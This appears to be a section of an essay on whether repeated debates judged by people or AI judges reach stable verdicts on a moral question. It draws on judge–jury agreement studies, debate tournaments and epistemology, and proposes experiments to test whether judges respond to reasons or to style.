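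Disagreement between judges is firmer evidence about their accuracy than agreement is. When two judges disagree on a question with one right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they agree on 60% of questions, they can be right no more than 80% of the time on average, whether or not they tend to make the same mistakes. If they agree on 95%, their average accuracy could be as high as 97.5% or as low as 2.5%.

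All of this assumes that a correct verdict exists. Spencer allows "correct" to mean either that the verdict applies the law properly to the evidence that came out at trial, or that it matches what an impartial observer with perfect information would decide. In the first sense, the correct verdict in a moral debate would be the one that the better reasons in that debate support. Two runs of the same debate could then have opposite correct verdicts if an advocate found an important reason in one and missed it in the other.

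Spencer also used the ratings of the evidence to estimate that about 10% of the defendants juries convicted in the later trials were not guilty, with a standard error of 3 points. The model assumes that judge and jury err independently once the true answer and their ratings of the evidence are known. Spencer acknowledges that strong but misleading evidence would violate this assumption. A very persuasive advocate for the wrong side could also violate it by leading every judge to the same mistake.

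### When a better lawyer argues the case

Comparing verdicts won by good and bad lawyers is normally misleading, because good lawyers may attract different clients. David Abrams and Albert Yoon (2007), in *The Luck of the Draw*, avoided this problem by studying felony cases in Las Vegas, where the public defender's office assigned cases to its lawyers at random. Lawyers with ten years' experience there reduced their clients' average time in prison by 17% compared with lawyers in their first year.

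James Anderson and Paul Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, studied murder defendants in Philadelphia who couldn't afford a lawyer. One in five was assigned a public defender, effectively at random, and the rest got court-appointed private lawyers. Compared with the appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced the murder conviction rate by 19% and the chance of a life sentence by 62%. Part of a lawyer's effect comes from finding witnesses or negotiating a plea, so these results don't isolate courtroom persuasion.

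Kalven and Zeisel had estimated a much smaller effect. *The Jury Selection in the Mitchell-Stans Conspiracy Trial* (1976) cites their finding that a better lawyer swayed the jury in only about 1% of trials, mainly because the opposing lawyers were evenly matched in eight cases out of ten. But Kalven and Zeisel treated differences between lawyers as one explanation for why judge and jury disagreed, so their analysis would have missed cases where a lawyer won over both.

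The random assignment studies compare unequal advocates, and it isn't clear what their results imply for equal ones. Suppose juries would convict 60% of defendants with an appointed lawyer (an invented figure). A 19% reduction makes that 49% with a public defender, so at least 11% of defendants would get a different result with the other kind of lawyer. These averages fit two possibilities. The kind of lawyer might completely determine the verdict for those defendants, because one kind always finds the crucial witness and the other never does. Two trials with the same lawyers would then always end the same way. Or every trial might depend partly on chance, with a better lawyer improving the odds, and then a second trial could easily end differently.

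The studies do show that advocacy can affect outcomes. If the difference between two lawyers can change a result, the difference between one lawyer's good and bad days might too, although it is probably smaller. Matching the advocates removes the difference between them but not the day-to-day variation in how each one performs.

### Why trials can't replace repeated debates

Trials provide almost no evidence about whether repeated debates on the same question reach the same verdict, because lawyers almost never argue the same case again from scratch before the same judge. Retrials usually follow a hung jury or a successful appeal, so the cases are unusual, and the lawyers have already seen what the other side will do.

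Trials also include a larger share of close cases than criminal charges as a whole, because defendants who face overwhelming evidence often plead guilty and prosecutors drop many weak cases. Judges and juries would probably agree more often across all charges. Many clear cases still reach trial, though, and judges called 57% of the cases in Gastwirth and Sinclair's analysis clear. In the study by Eisenberg and colleagues, judge and jury agreed in 88% of trials in Los Angeles and 89% in Phoenix, but in only 66% in the Bronx and 64% in Washington. The researchers warn that local habits of plea bargaining may send different kinds of cases to trial, so the gap may not reflect any difference between the juries.

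Legal rules make verdicts more uniform in ways that aren't possible in a moral debate. A court can exclude arguments or evidence, and it instructs the jury on what it must decide. Jurors in a criminal trial should also acquit if they aren't sure of guilt, so two juries that find both sides equally convincing should both acquit. Someone judging a moral debate who is equally unsure whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence has no agreed default.

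### The same motion in many rooms

Debating tournaments come closer to repeating a debate. In many, every room debates the same motion at the same time, and after the opening rounds the organisers pair teams with similar records. A motion about medical confidentiality might therefore produce 40 debates in an afternoon between roughly matched teams, though the teams and judges differ in each room.

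Some tournaments also record disagreement between judges. In American policy debate, panels of three judges in the knockout rounds usually vote without conferring. On a 2–1 panel, only one of the three pairs of judges agrees. If a share $S$ of panels split, the average agreement between two judges is therefore

$$1-\tfrac23S$$

If three-judge panels split on 30% of debates, two judges on the same panel would agree 80% of the time on average. If the judges tossed coins, the panels would split 75% of the time and two judges would agree half the time. In British parliamentary debate, four teams compete and the judges confer before ranking them, so the published result shows much less about what each judge first thought.

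Even good records of tournament results would not show whether debates give stable moral verdicts, because tournaments tell judges to score the debating and set aside their own view of the motion. A judge who is certain that doctors must keep confidences should still vote against a team that defended confidentiality badly. High agreement between judges would show that they recognise the same debating skills, not that they find the same moral conclusion convincing.

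Organisers also want motions that either side can win. If the side defending confidentiality won in 36 of the 40 rooms, they would consider the motion unfair and avoid reusing it. If it won in 20, they would be pleased, even though two random rooms would agree on the winning side only about half the time.

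## What instability shows about whether reasons decide the verdict

A judge hears ten debates on whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence to protect a stranger. Five end in favour of disclosure and five in favour of confidentiality. It is natural to infer that reasons didn't decide any of them. Written out, the inference has four steps:

1. The reasons for and against disclosure are the same in every run.
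2. The verdict changes from run to run.
3. Something that stays the same can't explain a change, so something other than the reasons made the difference.
4. Therefore, reasons didn't decide the verdict.

Step 1 is true of the reasons that exist. If the patient named the person he means to hurt, that counts in favour of disclosure whether or not anyone mentions it. But a judge can only respond to reasons that someone presents or the judge already has in mind. If the advocate for disclosure mentions the named victim in five runs and overlooks him in the other five, the judge may have responded sensibly all ten times. If so, the fault lies in the procedure, because luck determined which reasons the judge heard. Irving and colleagues' 2018 proposal relies on strong advocates not to miss a point like that.

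Step 2 can mislead because a two-way verdict can magnify a small change in the judge's opinion or hide a large one. A judge who is 52% inclined towards disclosure after one run and 48% after the next gives opposite verdicts, while a judge who goes from 95% to 55% gives the same verdict twice. Andow similarly argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that even if people's moral intuitions are fairly stable, the wording of a case can affect how strongly they hold them, and philosophers who rely on intuitions have to take that into account.

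Step 3 holds if both runs present the same reasons, but step 4 doesn't follow from it. "Reasons decided the verdict" could mean that different reasons would have changed the verdict, or at least made it less likely. It could also mean that the reasons explain why the judge chose this side over the other. Opposite verdicts on the same reasons rule out the second claim but not the first. Similarly, a feather can tip a balance with ten kilograms in each pan, but it would no longer matter if someone took a kilogram out of one pan.

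A judge's explanation doesn't settle whether the reasons it gives decided the verdict. In *Believing For a Reason*, Turri imagines a juror who has impeccable reasons to think the defendant guilty, but who disregards them and believes it because a coin came up heads. On Turri's account, we believe something for a reason only if the reason causes the belief in the right way, not by a fluke. This juror could still write an excellent opinion citing the disregarded reasons. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's AI judges wrote sound opinions for opposite sides of the same case, so an experimenter has to find out what would change the verdict.

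### When the reasons run out

An even split might mean that the reasons are almost exactly balanced, but it could also mean that the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. Suppose that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of tea tastes better to you. If they tasted equally good, a slightly improved coffee would taste better than the tea. Often it doesn't, and in those cases the original two weren't equal. A patient's trust and a stranger's safety are different enough that they might be on a par too.

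An experimenter could test for parity by making the case for disclosure slightly stronger, for example by making the patient's threat a little more specific. If the reasons were equal and luck had little effect, disclosure should start winning most runs. If the options were on a par, its share of wins should barely move until the improvement became large.

But luck can also hide the effect of a small improvement. In the threshold model from the theory section, adding 0.2 to a head start of zero raises the chance of winning from 50% to 92% when $s=0.1$, but only to 53% when $s=2$. The experimenter would have to try improvements of several sizes. Under the threshold model, the share of wins rises steadily from the start as the improvement grows, while parity might produce a flat stretch followed by a rise.

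The question might also have no determinate answer. If a doctor may disclose only "serious" threats, some threats will be borderline cases, and neither verdict about disclosing them would be a mistake.

In cases of parity or indeterminacy, something other than reasons determined the winner, but this isn't a criticism of the judge. Reasons may have ruled out many other answers, such as publishing the patient's notes, without settling the choice between the remaining two. A debate that forces the judge to choose a side hides this. Allowing the verdict "neither side has the better case" would reveal some of it.

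### Disagreement without fault

Two judges can also disagree without either reasoning badly. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls lists sources of disagreement among reasonable people, which he calls the burdens of judgment. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently, partly because their lives have differed. Many concepts are vague, and the considerations on each side may be of different kinds that are hard to compare. A nurse who has seen patients avoid treatment after a leak might reasonably give confidentiality more weight than someone who lost a relative to a violent patient.

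Vagueness and the difficulty of weighing unlike considerations could also lead the same judge to reverse a verdict. They would do so by making the judge's verdicts less precise, so a single verdict would still not deserve much trust.

Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, defends permissivism, the view that there is sometimes more than one rational response to the same evidence. On her view, what someone should believe depends partly on their standards for weighing evidence, and several sets of standards can be reasonable. She compares these sets to dials that respond to the same evidence and may point in different directions, though each dial points in only one direction at a time.

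On her view, then, the nurse and the bereaved relative can be excused for disagreeing, because they apply different standards. A judge who reverses between runs that contained different arguments can also be excused, because the evidence was different. But a judge who gives opposite verdicts on two readings of the same transcript can't be, unless the judge's standards changed in between.

### Learning that another run went the other way

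What should a judge think after finding for disclosure and then learning that half of the other runs went the other way? Philosophers call a similar problem "irrelevant influences". White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, starts by distinguishing the grounds for a belief, which support it, from its other causes, which only explain it. For example, if he remembers that Tom's baby is called Owen, that memory helps cause his belief that the baby is a boy, but it is also a reason to believe it.

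The best-known example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later noticed that Oxford students of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard students tended to reject, though both groups knew the same arguments. He found it disturbing that he might hold his view because of where he had studied. Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in Cohen's position could count it as good luck that his upbringing led him to the view his evidence supports.

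Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, argues against this response with a thought experiment. You read some data on pet therapy and find it convincing. The experimenters then tell you that they used subliminal cues to make half the participants misread the data, but won't say which half. You can't reasonably conclude that you were in the unaffected half on the grounds that pet therapy works and you believe it does. According to Vavova, you have to judge how likely you are to be mistaken without relying on the belief in question or the arguments that led you to it, and then adjust your confidence as far as you can.

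A judge who learns about the other runs is in much the same position. It isn't a good reply to say they were lucky to hear the debate with the good arguments, since a judge who heard a different run could say the same. Vavova also distinguishes the possibility of error from evidence that error is likely. Everyone knows that a different debate might have led them to a different verdict, but that alone is no reason to give up a verdict. A measured rate of reversal is more specific evidence. If disclosure wins 70% of runs and the question has one right answer, at most 70% of the verdicts can be right.

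Vavova thinks Cohen has reason to worry if there is a fact that one of the schools could get wrong. The same condition applies to moral questions. Someone who thinks there is a true answer about the doctor has to conclude that some of the runs reached the wrong verdict, while someone who denies this can accept the split without assuming any error.

White suggests that worries like Cohen's are really about disagreement with other intelligent people, or with people who might have existed. Vavova replies that if a dictator brainwashed everyone into the same belief, nobody would disagree, but everyone would still have reason to worry. The nurse's question from the measurement section is a milder version of her case, since the judges of each transcript all agreed even though another run could reverse their verdict.

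Schoenfield asks whether we should worry that a belief might be *irrational* or that it might be *false*. If an evil logic teacher may have put a reason-distorting drug in your coffee, both worries apply. But if you were raised in a religious community that gave you reasonable standards, and an atheist upbringing would have given you different but equally reasonable ones, your belief would have been rational either way. Schoenfield concludes that in this case you needn't lose much confidence. She argues that if you had to lose confidence because the belief might be false, people would have to give up their beliefs whenever more than one is rational.

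Either comparison could fit a debate. If a vivid but irrelevant story changed the verdict, the story acted like the drug. If each run presented different good arguments, both verdicts might have been rational. But the judge can read the other transcript in a few minutes, while a person raised in a religious community can't easily experience a different upbringing. It would be odd to stand by a verdict while choosing not to read reasons known to have led to the opposite one. This fits what Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls gray cases, where learning about an irrelevant factor doesn't justify giving up a belief but still gives a person a practical reason to address the worry.

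### Framing and moral intuitions

The closest philosophical argument to the argument from instability concerns framing effects, changes in people's judgements caused by the wording or order of cases. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, used these effects against moral intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without being inferred from anything else. As McDonald, Graves and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) explain, intuitionism depends on moral judgements coming from reliable processes. If irrelevant wording changes a judgement, that is evidence of an unreliable process. *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions* (2008) further supports the argument by citing people's tendency to judge an act differently when they perform it than when they watch it. An advocate could exploit that tendency by asking the judge to imagine being the doctor.

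The philosopher Joshua May replied that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) dispute his estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if its effects were as small as he claims.

Most experiments showed each wording to different people, so they can't show how many people would change their answer. If 60% approve of an act under one wording and 50% under another, anywhere from 10% to 90% of people might answer differently under the two wordings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore tested four types of framing on the same people in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, and concluded that their results strengthened the evidence against the reliability of moral judgements.

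Sinnott-Armstrong's argument doesn't apply directly to debates, because it concerns moral beliefs held without inference, and a debate gives the judge plenty to infer from. It doesn't rule out that people could justify their moral beliefs with arguments. But if verdicts depended on wording as much after a debate as before it, that would cast doubt on justification by argument as well as on the original intuitions.

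### Spread, muddle and ideal reflection

Some philosophers think the right answer to a moral question, at least for a given person, is whatever that person would conclude after ideal reflection. Unstable debates are awkward for this view, because a debate is a small step towards ideal reflection and might lead the same person to different conclusions.

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a very advanced AI should act on what people would want under better conditions. Arbital's later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, lists some of these conditions: people would know everything the AI knew, consider all the arguments, and understand themselves perfectly. The AI would act only to the extent that most people would predictably want the same things under those conditions.

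Yudkowsky named two ways a person's extrapolated wishes might fail to give clear guidance. "Spread" means the wishes are unpredictable, random or too hard to compute. His example is a person with a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" means they are inconsistent, as when a person who got the banana wouldn't want it.

A judge who finds for disclosure in half of all runs shows something like spread. Muddle is harder to detect. A judge might find for disclosure, then feel so troubled by the betrayal that he wishes he had chosen confidentiality, even though he would feel just as troubled about the victim if he had chosen it. He might still give the same verdict at the end of every debate. An experimenter would have to tell him that the hospital had acted on his verdict, then ask him again, to detect the muddle.

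More reflection might not solve the problem. *CEV*, a critical discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, includes the claim that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the harder it becomes to make them cohere. One suggested remedy is to combine people's present wishes first and then extrapolate the result. If the claim about extrapolation is right, longer debates between stronger advocates could drive judges further apart.

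In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) argues that people can't forever try to approximate the self they would become in ideal conditions, and must actively create themselves, often in the here and now. The paper lists indeterminacy as one problem for the view that a person's idealised self determines what they should value. If two equally good courses of reflection would lead the doctor to opposite conclusions, "what I would think after reflection" doesn't tell her what to do. She could treat one process as authoritative, such as a debate with three speeches per side, but that would be her choice rather than a discovery about which process is right.

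### Stable verdicts that ignore the arguments

Neither stability nor instability proves whether reasons played a part in the verdict. The table shows the four combinations of stability and responsiveness to arguments.

| | Responds to the content of the arguments | Ignores the content |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | Finds for disclosure in every run because the advocate always mentions the named victim, and would otherwise find for confidentiality | Finds for confidentiality in every run, whatever the advocates argue |
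| **Unstable** | Finds for disclosure only in the half of runs where the advocate mentions the named victim | Finds for whichever advocate tells the more vivid story, which varies from run to run |

By counting verdicts, an experimenter can tell which row a judge is in, but not which column. In the moral debates of Carro and colleagues (2025), for example, the same side usually won, which fits either cell in the top row.

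A debate judge in the left-hand column may still reason badly, for example by responding to a false claim or being impressed by the number of separate points. It can also be reasonable to ignore both speeches, as judges in the right-hand column may do. A debate judge asked whether a court judge should take a bribe might have thought about bribery long ago and know that she is unlikely to hear anything new. To distinguish her from someone who is just stubborn, an experimenter could change the facts so that the court judge is helping the police catch the person offering the bribe. If her verdict doesn't change, it probably didn't depend on reasons.

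### Telling the cases apart

The most direct test is to change the wording of the speeches but keep the reasons. Another model rewrites each speech, and the experimenter checks that the rewrite keeps every claim. If verdicts change more often than they do when the judge rereads the original speeches, the wording mattered. But wording can itself convey reasons. "Betraying a patient" and "warning a stranger" can describe the same act, but each draws attention to a different consideration, so a judge who responds to the change may be responding to something relevant.

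The opposite test keeps the style and replaces the reasons. The advocate speaks for just as long, with equal confidence and equally vivid examples, but defends disclosure by arguing that keeping secrets is tiring for doctors. If the judge is still as likely to favor disclosure, the judge is probably responding to style. Suttle and Lillis tried something related in their legal experiments by giving one side a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

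A placebo argument is a more extreme version. It sounds like an argument but adds no reason, for instance by repeating at length that doctors should disclose threats because disclosure is the right response to a threat. Comparing it with silence shows how much a side gains just by having someone speak for it. If real arguments do no better than placebos, the judge isn't responding to their content.

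Removing one argument at a time can show which ones a verdict depends on. The opponent's reply to the argument must also be removed, or the judge will learn about the argument from the reply. This test can miss arguments that matter. If either of two arguments would be enough to win, removing one doesn't change the verdict, so neither seems to matter. The experimenter should therefore also remove arguments in pairs.

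Reversing the order of the speeches is the easiest test to interpret, but it can only expose one irrelevant influence, the order itself. A judge who gives the same verdict in both orders may still favor a speech because it is longer.

Finally, an experimenter can compare the reasons cited by judges who agree. If nine of ten judges favour disclosure and all nine cite the named victim, that is better evidence of a shared response to a reason than if they cite nine different things. But people and AI systems can both give reasons that had no effect on their verdicts. The experimenter can check for this with the removal test, by taking the named victim out of the debate and showing the new version to similar judges. If the first group's explanations were accurate, far fewer of the second group should favour disclosure.

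### An example with invented numbers

A single experiment can combine two of these tests. In this invented example, the case notes always say that the patient named his intended victim. The advocate for disclosure uses either this strong reason or the weak one about secrets being tiring, and presents it either vividly or plainly. The speech for confidentiality stays the same. Each AI judge hears 200 separately written speeches of each of the four kinds, and hears each speech once. The table shows the share of verdicts for disclosure. The last column shows what run agreement would be if all four kinds were equally common in ordinary debates.

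| Judge | Strong reason, vivid | Strong reason, plain | Weak reason, vivid | Weak reason, plain | Run agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | 80% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 0.505 |
| Ben | 55% | 55% | 55% | 55% | 0.505 |
| Cleo | 80% | 30% | 80% | 30% | 0.505 |
| Dov | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Ava, Ben and Cleo all have the same run agreement, barely above that of a coin toss. But changing the reason moves Ava's average from 40% to 70% and has no effect on Ben or Cleo. Changing the style moves Ava's average by 20 points and Cleo's by 50. Dov is perfectly stable and responds to neither change. Anyone choosing a judge for stability alone would pick Dov, even though only Ava responds to the quality of the reason.

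With 200 verdicts of each kind, the standard error of each of Ava's two effects is about 3.3 points, so both are clearly real. Showing that she cares more about reasons than style is much harder. The gap between the two effects equals the difference between her verdicts on plain speeches with the strong reason (60%) and vivid speeches with the weak one (50%), which is 10 points with a standard error of about 5.

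The experiment also leaves most of Ava's instability unexplained. Her verdicts differ between two ordinary runs 49.5% of the time. They would still differ between two runs of the same kind 43% of the time on average, because of other differences between the speeches or because she decides partly at random. Having her read each speech twice would separate these two causes.

The most serious objection to this experiment is that someone has to decide which reason is strong. Without an answer key, the experimenter's opinion might be no better than the judge's, and it would be circular to count agreement with the experimenter as responsiveness to reasons.

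Using flaws that people on both sides would recognise partly avoids this problem. An argument can contradict the case notes, reach a conclusion that doesn't follow, or rely on something plainly irrelevant such as the patient's surname. A judge who responds equally to sound and flawed arguments fails by almost anyone's standard. But a judge who detects every such flaw might still weigh trust against safety badly, and this test wouldn't reveal it.

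### What to do with an unstable verdict

Suspending judgement is the most cautious response, and it fits Vavova's advice when a judge has good reason to think the verdict is a mistake but can't tell in which direction. But the doctor still has to act. While she waits, she keeps the patient's confidence, so the confidentiality side gets the outcome it argued for even though it hasn't won the argument. Suspending judgement is more attractive when delay does little harm, or when the doctor can use the time to find out how serious the threat is.

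Reporting the distribution is more informative. A hospital could learn, for example, that disclosure won 14 of 20 debates. But people are likely to read that 70% as the probability that disclosure is right, when it is only the rate at which certain advocates persuaded a certain judge. In the threshold model, strengthening both advocates equally can bring the rate closer to 50% even if the reasons stay the same. In deciding what to do, the hospital would also need to consider how bad each mistake would be, since a 30% chance of preventing a death might justify disclosure when the same chance of sparing someone embarrassment probably wouldn't.

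Taking the majority verdict over many runs gives a definite answer, but it also repeats any bias the judge has. Cleo favours disclosure 55% of the time only because half of the speeches for it are vivid. If the advocate learned to make every speech vivid, Cleo would favour disclosure 80% of the time. The majority would then come out for disclosure much more reliably, even though the case for it would be no better.

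Counting votes also ignores the arguments. If an important point comes up in only one of ten runs, that run should perhaps outweigh the other nine. When the arguments differ between runs, it might be better to collect every distinct one, give both sides the full list, and hold one more debate. The list would have to be short enough for the judge to take in, and whoever compiled it could influence the result by leaving out or merging arguments.

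The remaining response is to treat both options as permissible. That is appropriate if the options really are on a par, but instability alone doesn't show that they are, because Ben's verdicts would be just as unstable on a question with an obvious answer. Schoenfield defends permission to *believe* either answer, which is different from permission to *act* on either one. If disclosure would seriously wrong the patient, it would do so even though reasonable judges disagree about it.

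White objects to permissivism, the view that the same evidence can rationally support opposite beliefs. If both beliefs are rational, he asks, why not take a pill that gives you one of them at random instead of examining the evidence? Schoenfield answers that people trust their own standards to lead them towards the truth, and a random pill might give them a belief that conflicts with those standards. This is a good answer for two judges who each reach the same verdict every time, but a judge who reaches opposite verdicts on the same arguments with the same standards can't use it, because the debate already gives that judge one verdict or the other much as the pill would.

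Treating instability as permission would also be easy to exploit. A hospital that wanted to disclose confidences would only need advocates good enough to split the judge's verdicts about evenly.
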